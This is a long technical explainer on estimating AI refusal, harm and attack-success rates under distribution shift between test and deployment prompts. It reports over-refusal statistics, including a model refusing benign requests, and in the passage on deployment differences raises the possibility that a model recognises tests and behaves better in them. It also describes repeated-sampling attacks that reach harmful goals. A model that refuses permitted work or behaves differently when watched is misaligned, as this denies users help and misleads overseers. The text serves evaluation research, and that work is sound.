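# Estimating refusal, harm and attack success rates when deployment prompts differ from test prompts

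## What do safety rates measure, and why do they change in deployment?

A safety rate is the percentage of cases in which a large language model refuses a request, produces something harmful or gives way to an attack. Developers measure such rates before release by running the model on a fixed set of test prompts and counting the outcomes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes evaluations of this kind, and that regulators have begun to treat them as the main empirical basis for oversight. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.)

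The people who later use the model send it different prompts from the ones in the test. Evaluators draw their prompts from the test distribution, P, while the prompts the model receives in use follow the deployment distribution, Q. A rate that is very precise for P can be badly wrong for Q. Drug trials raise the same difficulty, since doctors go on to prescribe the drug to patients who never took part.

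### Refusals, harms and successful attacks

Refusal, harm and attack success rates are all averages of yes/no outcomes. Each prompt scores 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the rate is the sum of these scores divided by the number of prompts, n. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a 1 and which prompts to include.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. It is hard to interpret on its own because it counts appropriate refusals, such as declining to help someone make a weapon, together with unhelpful ones, such as declining to help with chemistry homework. Evaluators therefore tend to measure harmful and benign prompts separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports an over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts the model declined to engage with, and a harmless response rate,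 the share of harmful prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the requested harm. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) likewise scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it produced unsafe content on toxic ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the benign prompts in one benchmark and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of the toxic ones.

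The harm rate is the share of prompts that lead to a response that a judge considers harmful. The judge is a person or, more often, another model, and judges differ in strictness. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively, so its judge flagged many answers that contained procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. A harm rate therefore depends on the scoring rule, even when the judge makes no mistakes in applying it.

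The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, but what counts as one attack varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published ASRs usually give the share of attack *goals* reached, regardless of how many attempts that took. In one comparison they examine, a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the new attack could use the most promising of 392 responses per goal, while the established one had only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁹²). Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safer models in an earlier study, 50 times each at a setting that makes its output more random. They reached 83% of the goals without using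 any attack technique.

An attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a much stricter measure, which counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attacks.

### The quantity wanted and the quantity computed

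Statisticians distinguish the estimand, the quantity one wants to know, from the estimator, a rule for guessing it from data. For a deployment decision, the estimand is a rate under Q. The usual estimator is the plain average, which is the share of test prompts drawn from P that have the outcome, with equal weights and no correction.

Let x be a prompt, including any conversation before it, and let h(x) be the probability of the outcome on that prompt. The outcome has a probability because a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) stress in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* that a single sample can show a refusal even when the model has a substantial probability of producing harmful continuations. In an old disclosure about Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 test prompts,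 after sampling five responses to each. On one of those four prompts, about half of the samples were harmful. As Kaur notes, these figures give the share of prompts with at least one harmful response but leave the share of harmful responses unknown, which matters because users receive individual responses.

The rate under Q is then the average of h(x) over the prompts in use, each weighted by how often it occurs:

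rate under Q = Σ Q(x) h(x)

The rate under P is the same sum with P(x) in place of Q(x). The model may also behave differently once it is in a product, so let h′(x) be the chance of the outcome under deployment conditions. If A is the plain average from the test, its total error splits exactly into three parts:

A − Σ Q(x) h′(x) = [A − Σ P(x) h(x)] + [Σ P(x) h(x) − Σ Q(x) h(x)] + [Σ Q(x) h(x) − Σ Q(x) h′(x)]

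The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from the particular prompts and responses the evaluators happened to draw. The middle bracket is the effect of a changed mix of prompts. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix changes but h stays the same. The last bracket is the effect of changed behaviour on the same prompts. The brackets can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a test result may be close to the deployed rate by luck.

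Only the sampling error shrinks as the test grows.

### A running example

In this invented example, half the prompts in a test set have harmful intent and half are ordinary. The model's harm rate is 2% on the harmful-intent prompts and 0.01% on the ordinary ones. It refuses 98% of the harmful-intent prompts and 3% of the ordinary ones. In deployment, 0.5% of prompts have harmful intent, and h stays fixed throughout.

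| | Harmful-intent prompts | Ordinary prompts | All prompts, test | All prompts, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% | | |
| Share of deployment | 0.5% | 99.5% | | |
| Harm rate | 2% | 0.01% | 1.005% | about 0.02% |
| Refusal rate | 98% | 3% | 50.5% | about 3.5% |

Both right-hand columns describe the same model. Its harm rate in deployment is one-fiftieth of its rate in the test, and it refuses about one prompt in 29 in deployment, compared with one in two in the test.

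### What more test prompts can fix

For n independent prompts and a true rate p under P, the standard error of the plain average (its typical distance from p) is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 prompts and the example's rate of 1.005%, the standard error is 0.32 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. With a million prompts, the standard error falls to 0.01 points, but the average would still be off by a factor of fifty as an estimate of the rate under Q.

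The formula fails when the test finds no harm, because putting 0 in place of p gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluators had proved the model harmless. Evaluators usually use the rule of three instead. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the rate. Kaur calculates that zero harms in 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, put the upper limit at 0.57%, or one in 174. That limit is useful for a common harm but nearly useless for a rare one. A model that does harm once in a thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of doing none in 520, and evaluators would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

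All this assumes that prompts are independent, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If answers within a family tend to agree, the prompt count n overstates how much information the test provides. In one of Kaur's illustrations, families of 25 prompts with a within-family correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective number of prompts to about 29% of the actual number. By that rough correction, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

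In a million deployment prompts from the running example, the 5,000 with harmful intent produce 100 harms and the 995,000 ordinary ones produce 99.5. Ordinary prompts therefore cause half of the harm in deployment, but only 0.5% of the harm in the test. A test of 1,000 prompts includes 500 ordinary ones and will record no harm on them about 95% of the time. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.6% for the harm rate on ordinary prompts, sixty times the true rate. Sampling error is modest for the test's overall harm rate but very large, relative to the true rate, for ordinary prompts.

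### When the mix of prompts changes

Developers seldom choose test prompts to resemble traffic, because a test of typical prompts would contain few harmful requests and almost every model would pass. OpenAI built its main safety benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra around conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." This selection is sensible because the benchmarks are meant to compare models on hard cases.

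Reported refusal rates for Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, show how much a rate can depend on the mix of prompts. Classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects, and route them to a different model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported about 35%. Anthropic's early figure, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, was that more than 95% of sessions involved no handover. These figures use different units (questions, tasks and whole sessions), so one should not be divided by another, but they could all be correct.

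A test with the wrong mix of prompts can also rank models incorrectly. Suppose a rival to the model in the running example has a harm rate of 1% on harmful-intent prompts and 0.05% on ordinary ones. In the test, the rival looks about twice as safe, with a harm rate of 0.525% against 1.005%. But in deployment its harm rate is nearly three times as high, at about 0.055% against 0.02%.

Rates within a group are more stable. The 2% rate on harmful-intent prompts doesn't change just because those prompts are rarer in deployment, which is a good reason to publish over-refusal and harmful compliance separately instead of as one blended figure. But if real harmful requests differ from the test's in language, subject or how cleverly they are written, the mix inside the group has changed, and the 2% can change too.

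### When the model behaves differently

Under covariate shift, the model treats each prompt as it did in the test, but in deployment it often treats the same prompt differently. Anthropic evaluated Claude Fable 5.1 twice on its harmful and benign prompts: once through the programming interface with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation), and once with the near-final system prompt of the consumer site claude.ai. With the system prompt, the harmless response rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so the harmful response rate fell about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%, although the simulated users asked the same things. Over-refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. Both runs left out further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, so h′(x) for the finished product may differ again.

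A model's behaviour can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models on a fixed set of 542 biology prompts. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

Safety rates can also change in deployment if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or evaluation. The model labelled 5.4% of real traffic as evaluation, and almost 100% of the material from traditional tests such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. Labelling conversations correctly when asked doesn't show that a model behaves differently in tests, and coding benchmarks are not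 refusal tests. But if a model does behave better in tests it recognises, a larger test of the same kind would only measure that better behaviour more precisely.

Whether a change counts as a changed mix or changed behaviour depends partly on what x includes. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) used a judge model to rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. Without information about the user, the judge scored the answers 5, "safe". Given the information that the user was highly vulnerable, it scored identical answers 3, "somewhat unsafe". If x is only the text of the prompt, h(x) changes when the model is deployed to more vulnerable users, whereas if x also includes the user's circumstances, h stays the same and the mix changes. Both descriptions are legitimate, but an evaluator who assumes covariate shift has to say what x contains, because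 the assumption may hold for the fuller description and fail for the text alone.

A developer with access to real traffic can separately measure the effects of the artificial test environment and the change in prompt mix. OpenAI replays past conversations through a model and compares the results with what happened in use. Replaying an already deployed model on its own traffic holds the prompts fixed, so any discrepancy comes from the artificial environment. Comparing forecasts made from older prompts with forecasts made from the prompts that later arrived isolates the change in mix. The developer cannot make this second comparison before release, and people outside the company cannot make it at all.

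### Assuming a limit on the shift

Without further assumptions, a test can't establish anything about the deployment distribution Q if nobody has seen Q. Kaur supposes that a model does harm only on one kind of prompt, which is extremely rare in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. A test of almost any feasible size will then show no harm, even though the deployed model does harm almost all the time.

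The standard approach is to assume that Q lies within some stated distance of P. The set of all distributions within that distance is called a shift ball, and the distance is its radius. Total variation, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance are three ways to measure it, and they allow very different shifts. Once evaluators have chosen a distance measure and a radius, they can compute how far the rate under Q could lie from the rate under P, but this bound is guaranteed only if Q lies within the assumed radius.

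The same assumption lets us compare estimators by their worst case, which is the largest expected error an estimator could make in any situation the assumptions allow. The estimator with the smallest worst-case error is called minimax optimal. This ranking holds only under those assumptions, and even a minimax optimal estimator can have a large error. For example, if Q can be anything, the rate in deployment could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A rule that ignores the data and always estimates 50% is then minimax optimal for absolute error, because it is never off by more than 50 percentage points and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error.

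If P and Q are distributions of prompts, a ball around P limits only how far the mix of prompts can shift. It assumes that h(x) stays fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a new system prompt that changes the model's answers, whatever the radius. An evaluator can define the ball over prompts and outcomes together, but the radius then has to be large enough to cover both kinds of change.

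## How far can a rate move if total variation or KL divergence is bounded?

Total variation (TV) and KL divergence both compare the probabilities that P and Q give to the same prompts. TV adds up the differences between those probabilities, while KL divergence averages the logarithms of their ratios. A bound on either one limits how far the harm rate under Q can be from p, the rate under P, and p is the only test result needed to calculate that limit. We assume for now that the evaluator knows p exactly.

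### Total variation

TV is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. It also equals half the sum of the differences over single prompts:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

Total variation (TV) distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no prompts in common. It is the smallest share of prompts you would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. If the TV distance d is 0.05, replacing 50 of every 1,000 test prompts is enough. In the worst case, the model did no harm on any of those 50 and does harm on every replacement, so the harm rate rises by five percentage points. In the best case, it falls by five. If the harm rate on the test distribution is p, the rate under Q therefore lies between p − d and p + d, cut off at 0 and 1.

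The rate changes by Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) h(x). Since the chance of harm h(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when h(x) is 1 wherever Q exceeds P and 0 everywhere else, in which case it equals d.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the same bound to a language model's rate of wrong answers when the problems change. If the same model and checker handle both sets of problems, the outcome distributions can't be further apart in TV than the problem distributions.

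If the test rate p is 0.5%, a TV radius of 0.05 allows a deployed rate of up to 5.5%, eleven times the test rate. If p is a hundred times lower, at 0.005%, the upper limit is still 5.005%. When harms are rare, the radius makes up nearly all of the limit, so the limit barely differs between a good model and an excellent one.

### KL divergence

KL divergence averages the log ratio of the two probabilities over the prompts in deployment:

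KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If deployment contained only half of the test's prompts, each twice as common as in the test, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

To get from prompts to a rate, take each prompt together with the model's response and sort these cases into harmful and harmless ones. Adding the response doesn't change the divergence, because under covariate shift the model responds to each prompt with the same probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. Let p and q be the shares of harmful cases under P and Q. The divergence then splits exactly:

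KL(Q||P) = kl(q||p) + q × (divergence among harmful cases) + (1 − q) × (divergence among harmless cases)

Here kl(q||p) is the divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities q and p:

kl(q||p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Divergences are never negative, so kl(q||p) can't exceed KL(Q||P). Grouping outcomes therefore cannot increase the divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality. If the KL radius is r, the deployed rate q must satisfy kl(q||p) ≤ r. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses this step for a family of divergences. The step replaces a search over every distribution in the ball with a search over one number, which a computer can finish almost instantly by repeatedly halving the search interval.

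With p = 0.5% and a radius of 0.05 nats, the largest allowed q is about 4.1%. In the worst-case deployment, each harmful case becomes about eight times as common and each harmless one about 4% rarer, so the mix within each group stays the same. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) shows that, in general, for graded costs, the worst-case shift multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to exp(λ × cost), where λ grows with the size of the shift.

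The KL limit of 4.1% is lower than the TV limit of 5.5%, but that doesn't make KL the tighter measure, because a TV distance of 0.05 and a KL divergence of 0.05 nats are different amounts of shift.

Pinsker's inequality, TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(Q||P)/2), converts a KL bound into a TV bound. *ThinkSafe* (2026) includes a short derivation from the same split into two groups, which drops the divergences inside the groups and uses kl(q||p) ≥ 2(q − p)². For p = 0.5% and a KL radius of 0.05 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a TV distance of up to 0.158. Adding that to p limits q to about 16%, four times the limit from solving for q directly. The gap is this large because 2(q − p)² approximates kl(q||p) well only when p is near one half. At p = 0.5%, kl(q||p) rises about fifty times as steeply as 2(q − p)² for small changes. When starting from a KL radius, it is therefore better to solve for q directly,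 which is hardly more work.

Namkoong and colleagues also solve the inverse problem, finding the smallest shift that could push a system's average loss past a chosen threshold. They argue that engineers find it easier to name a tolerable loss than a plausible divergence. For a yes/no rate, the smallest such shift is kl(y||p), where y is the highest tolerable rate. If p = 0.5% and the developer would accept 2%, a shift of only 0.013 nats could be enough to reach the threshold. The developer still has to judge whether the real shift is smaller than that.

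### The bounds in the running example

In the running example, harmful-intent prompts make up 50% of the test and 0.5% of deployment. If the mix inside each group stays the same, the TV distance is 0.495 and the divergence is

0.005 log(0.005/0.5) + 0.995 log(0.995/0.5) ≈ 0.66 nats

Suppose that the evaluator somehow knows these distances exactly and uses them as the radii.

| | Radius | Harm rate | Refusal rate |
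|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the test | | 1.005% | 50.5% |
| Allowed by TV | 0.495 | 0% to 50.5% | 1.0% to 100% |
| Allowed by KL divergence of Q from P | 0.66 nats | 0% to 27% | 0.7% to 99.7% |
| True rate in deployment | | 0.02% | 3.5% |

All four ranges contain the true rate, as they must. But the upper limits on harm are more than a thousand times the true harm rate, even though the evaluator got the size of the shift right.

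One reason is that a ball contains shifts in every direction. A deployment in which 99.5% of prompts have harmful intent is as far from the test, in both TV and KL, as the real one, in which 0.5% do. Any ball that contains the real deployment therefore also contains the 99.5% deployment, where the harm rate is 1.99%. An evaluator who knew which way the mix had moved could rule out the 99.5% deployment, and one who knew the new mix could correct the estimate by reweighting.

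The rest of the gap, from 2% up to 27% or 50%, comes from shifts inside the groups. A harm rate of 2% on harmful-intent prompts could mean that every such prompt has a 2% chance of producing harm, in which case no change of mix could push the overall rate above 2%. Or the model could always fail on one harmful-intent prompt in fifty and never on the others, in which case a deployment full of those prompts would have a harm rate far above 2%. The bounds allow for the second possibility because they use only the overall rate. Evaluators can tell the two possibilities apart by sampling several responses to each prompt.

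The bounds are not always so loose. The deployed refusal rate of 3.5% is close to the lowest values that the TV and KL balls allow, because refusals happen almost entirely on harmful-intent prompts, and those prompts became rare. A TV or KL limit is informative when the shift mainly changes the share of prompts that produce the outcome, but the evaluator can't tell from the radius whether it does.

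### Prompts that the test never contained

If deployment includes a kind of prompt that has zero probability in the test, the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is infinite for those prompts, and so is KL(Q||P). Suppose 1% of deployment prompts are in a language that the test left out. The TV distance can be as small as 0.01, but no KL ball contains this deployment, however large its radius, so the KL limit doesn't apply.

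*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) describes f-divergences, the family that includes KL and TV, as capturing shifts that reweight existing types. However, a plain TV ball also allows new types, up to a share of d. The description fits a version of TV restricted to P's support, the prompts that P can produce. Most of the literature uses this restricted version, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), so readers need to check which version a published TV guarantee covers.

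The same problem appears when a test finds no harm. If the evaluator puts p = 0 into the KL formula, kl(q||0) is infinite for every q above zero, so the worst-case rate is zero at any finite radius. Reweighting harmless cases can't produce a harmful one. A small test with no failures would then seem to guarantee a harm rate of zero under any shift with finite KL divergence.

The remedy is to replace the observed rate with an upper confidence limit before applying the shift. In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) build such a limit partly from the coin-flip divergence, kl. With n independent prompts and an observed rate p̂, they find the largest p for which kl(p̂||p) is at most log(1/δ)/n, where δ is the accepted chance of error. For zero observed harms and δ = 5%, this gives almost exactly 3/n, the rule of three.

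Zero harms in 520 prompts puts an upper limit of 0.57% on p. The deployed rate could then be as high as 4.3% within a KL radius of 0.05 nats, or 5.6% within a TV radius of 0.05. Zero harms in 3,000 prompts lowers the limit on p to 0.1% and the two deployed limits to 2.3% and 5.1%. More testing lowers the KL limit slowly, but it cannot lower the TV limit below the TV radius.

Unlike TV, KL also depends on the order of its arguments. In the running example, KL(Q||P) is 0.66 nats, but KL(P||Q) is 1.96. Bounding KL(P||Q) at 1.96 nats allows harm rates of up to 87%. This bound permits new kinds of prompts in deployment, as long as every kind of prompt in the test can still occur, so zero harm in the test no longer implies zero harm in the worst case. With p = 0 and a radius of 0.05 nats, the limit is 4.9%. A safety claim that mentions "a KL divergence of 0.05" is therefore incomplete unless it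 gives the direction.

### A certificate from the Hellinger distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use a third measure, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

H(P, Q) = √(½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²)

Like TV, it is symmetric, runs from 0 to 1 and stays below 1 when only part of deployment is new. For the deployment with 1% of prompts in an untested language, it can be as small as 0.07.

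Their method treats the model as a black box. An evaluator needs a loss that lies between 0 and some maximum M, along with its mean and variance under P. The loss can be a yes/no outcome or a graded harm score. For every Q within Hellinger distance ρ of P, the mean loss is then at most

mean + 2C √variance + ρ²(2 − ρ²) [M − mean − variance/(M − mean)]

where C = (1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)). The formula holds only up to a maximum radius, which depends on the mean and variance. Weber and colleagues also give a matching lower limit.

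The proof treats the square roots of a distribution's probabilities as a vector, which has length one. The Hellinger distance between P and Q fixes the angle between their vectors. The mean and variance of the loss fix the position of a third vector, the loss multiplied by the vector for P. The angles between three vectors constrain one another, which limits how large the loss under Q can be.

For a yes/no outcome, the mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the evaluator again needs only the test rate. With p = 0.5%, a radius of 0.1 allows a harm rate of up to 4.4%, and a radius of 0.2 allows up to 12%. The shift in the running example has a Hellinger distance of 0.49, which allows a harm rate of up to 53%, because switching to Hellinger distance still doesn't account for the direction of the shift.

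The variance of graded scores substantially affects how far their average can move. Suppose two models have an average harm score of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the first model scores either 0 or 1 on every prompt, a radius of 0.1 allows its average to reach 0.129. If the second model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, its limit is 0.083, because it has fewer extreme failures that a shift in prompts could make more common.

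Weber and colleagues computed certificates for large image classifiers and for language classifiers such as BERT. They generated 100,000 random changes in the mix of classes for datasets of images and Yelp reviews. The measured errors all fell within the certified limits, but with a clear gap. They attribute the gap partly to the fact that random shifts miss the worst case, and partly to the fact that the ball covers many kinds of shift besides changes in the class mix.

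The certificate came much closer to the measured error in a test with coloured digits. The classifier had learned to rely on colour, and the researchers mixed in more and more digits with the colours swapped, so the shift directly targeted the model's weakness. The two experiments fit the pattern in the running example, where the limits were loose for harm and nearly tight for refusals.

Kang and colleagues extended the certificate to text generation. They tested Llama-2-7b with retrieved documents added to its prompts, and measured risk by how little each output overlapped with a reference text. The certified risk rose roughly in line with the Hellinger distance and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2, less than half the shift in the running example. They measured text quality, not harm, and created the shifts by reweighting existing test data.

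Both teams account for sampling error, but partly with tools that suit common outcomes better than rare ones. One is Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on the error of an average that ignores how rare the outcome is. With 1,000 prompts and 99% confidence, its margin is about five percentage points, ten times the whole harm rate when p = 0.5%. For a rare yes/no harm, an evaluator would do better to put a binomial upper limit on p directly into the formula.

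### Limiting the shift to subpopulations

The limits are much lower if deployment has to resemble a sizeable part of the test. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) estimates a model's average loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up a given share s of the data. No prompt in such a subpopulation can be more than 1/s times as common as it was in the test, so the harm rate can't exceed p/s. With p = 0.5% and s = 20%, the limit is 2.5%.

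In the running example, ordinary prompts become 1.99 times as common in deployment and harmful-intent prompts become rarer. The deployment therefore looks like a subpopulation containing just over half of the test, and its harm rate can be at most 1.99 × 1.005%, or 2.0%. This bound is still a hundred times the true rate, but it is far below the 27% and 50% from the KL and TV balls. Those balls include deployments in which a few rare prompts become much more common, which a cap on the ratio rules out.

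Subbaswamy and colleagues narrow the set further by letting the user hold some variables fixed. They examined a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked how accurate it would be if doctors ordered a laboratory test differently for the same kinds of patients. They estimated the worst-case accuracy from one hospital's data and compared it with the model's accuracy at a second hospital, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. The two roughly matched. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the researchers used the second hospital's known ordering rate to choose the subpopulation size for it.

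Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, also prefer subpopulations to distance balls, which they consider mathematically convenient but hard to interpret. A developer can explain to outsiders what it means to perform well on every group that makes up at least 20% of the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues call their earlier estimator "debiased" because it is meant to correct for errors in the predicted loss of each kind of case, but Li and colleagues say that the correction is wrong and that the proof contains important errors. They offer their own estimator.

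Neither method can assess situations that are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, where some events happen that never happen in an emergency department, so evaluators can't reliably judge a model's performance there from emergency department data. For the same reason, they can't estimate the harm rate in long conversations by reweighting a test that contains only single messages.

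## What does a Wasserstein bound say when every prompt changes a little?

Suppose users of a deployed model send the same requests as in the test, but add a "please" that the test prompts lack. No deployment prompt then exactly matches a test prompt, so the TV distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. Neither bounds the harm rate, even though the prompts have barely changed, because both measures ignore how similar two different prompts are. Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity, so it suits gradual changes such as rewording, new slang or a more formal register, which affect nearly every prompt but change each one only slightly.

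### Couplings

A coupling of P and Q is a way of drawing a test prompt X and a deployment prompt Y as a pair, so that X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q. It amounts to a plan for turning one distribution into the other, because it specifies where each bit of probability goes. If d(X, Y) is the distance between the paired prompts, then

W₁(P, Q) = min E[d(X, Y)]

W₂(P, Q) = √(min E[d(X, Y)²])

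where each minimum runs over all couplings. Wasserstein-1 is the least average distance that the prompts have to move, and Wasserstein-2 squares the distances before averaging, so long moves count for more.

If every prompt has to move by 0.02, W₁ and W₂ are both 0.02, while TV is 1. If 2% of prompts have to move by 1 and the rest stay put, W₁ is again 0.02, but W₂ is 0.14 and TV is 0.02. W₁ never exceeds W₂, so any limit that holds within a W₁ radius also holds within a W₂ radius of the same size.

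The shift in the running example isn't small by this measure either. If harmful-intent and ordinary prompts are a distance of about 1 apart, turning the test mix into the deployment mix requires moving 49.5% of the prompts that distance, so W₁ is about 0.495.

### What counts as a small change

To use a Wasserstein distance, an evaluator needs a way to measure the distance between any two prompts. Researchers usually convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measure the distance between the lists. Embedding models differ in which texts they place close together. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) avoids an outside embedding model by averaging the final-layer activations of the language model itself. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which detects machine-written text, also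 uses a model's internal representations. It assumes a bound on their shift in W₁ distance and derives bounds on the detector's error rates.

Which shifts count as small depends on the choice of distance. Translating a prompt into Chinese changes every character but may barely move it in a multilingual embedding. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" share most of their words, so a distance based on wording would place them close together. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (Ichiba and Shi, 2026) describes the trade-off in choosing a distance in finance. A distance tailored to one event can give sharp limits for that event but usually not for others, while a generic distance is reusable but may be too coarse.

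An embedding distance may also be a poor predictor of the behaviour of interest. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) measured how far the output of various language models lay from the ChatGPT text used to train detectors of AI writing. The detectors' performance did not drop more at larger W₂ distances. The rank correlations between distance and drop were −0.37 and −0.32, so the drops were, if anything, smaller at larger distances, but neither correlation is clearly different from zero. Detectors are not chat models, but an evaluator who plans to use an embedding distance for refusals or harms should run the same check.

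### The limit for a smooth score

Suppose a judge gives each response a graded harm score, and let s(x) be the expected score on prompt x. Suppose also that s changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that |s(y) − s(x)| ≤ L × d(x, y) for any two prompts. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) Then, for any coupling,

|E[s(Y)] − E[s(X)]| ≤ E|s(Y) − s(X)| ≤ L × E[d(X, Y)]

The left-hand side contains only the mean scores under Q and P, so it is the same for every coupling. We can therefore choose the coupling with the smallest average distance, which makes the right-hand side L × W₁(P, Q). If Q lies within a W₁ radius r of P, the mean score moves by at most L × r. With L = 1 and r = 0.02, if the mean score is 0.05 in the test, it is between 0.03 and 0.07 in deployment. The units of distance don't matter, because doubling all distances doubles r and halves L.

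L has to hold for every pair of prompts, and even graded safety scores can change sharply after a small rewording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports scores from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe, for differently worded refusals to the same prompts. Replacing one standard refusal with "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" lowered the average safety score only from 0.999 to 0.981, but on one prompt the score changed by 0.96. If the two sentences were 0.2 apart, L would have to be at least 4.8. The smooth-score limit would then allow the average to change by 0.96, about fifty times as much as it did.

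### Why the limit fails for a yes/no label

A yes/no harm label has no useful Lipschitz constant L. If one prompt gets a harmless answer and a rewording at distance 0.001 gets a harmful one, L is at least 1,000, because the label changes by 1 over that distance. If every test prompt gets a harmless answer but lies 0.001 away from a prompt that gets a harmful one, the harm rate can rise from 0 to 100% within a W₁ radius of 0.001.

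The harm rate is the average of h(x), the chance of harm on each prompt x. The smooth-score limit would apply if an evaluator knew that h changes slowly from prompt to prompt. Randomness in the model's output can make h change more gradually, but evaluators often run models at temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next word. At that setting, h is close to 0 or 1 on most prompts, and it has to jump somewhere between the prompts where it is near 0 and those where it is near 1.

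Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for such jumps in refusals of harmless requests. They generated five rewordings of each of 2,000 requests, all required to stay close to the original in a sentence embedding, and compared every refused prompt with the five nearest prompts that the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. But by the researchers' index, 41% of Mistral's refusals severely contradicted its nearby acceptances, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore have very different boundaries between refusing and accepting. However, the index rises as the refused prompt and its neighbours differ more in their tokens and in the model's predictions, so it doesn't measure how small a change can flip the decision.

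### The worst-case harm rate

Even without smoothness, an evaluator can calculate a limit from the distance between each test prompt and the nearest harmful one. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) derived the formula in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* for problems such as estimating an insurer's chance of ruin when the model of its reserves is slightly wrong.

Let A be the set of prompts that lead to harm, treating the outcome on each prompt as fixed, and let c(x, A) be the distance from prompt x to the nearest prompt in A. This distance is zero for prompts that are already in A. The highest harm rate within a W₁ radius r is

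worst-case rate = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + E[max(0, 1 − λ c(X, A))] }

where X follows P. One can read λ as a price per unit of distance. Moving a prompt into A gains one harmful case and costs λ c(x, A), so the move pays only if the prompt is closer to A than 1/λ. The worst-case shift therefore spends the whole budget r on the prompts nearest to the harmful region and leaves the others where they are. If many prompts lie at the same distance, the budget may run out partway through them, and then only some of them move.

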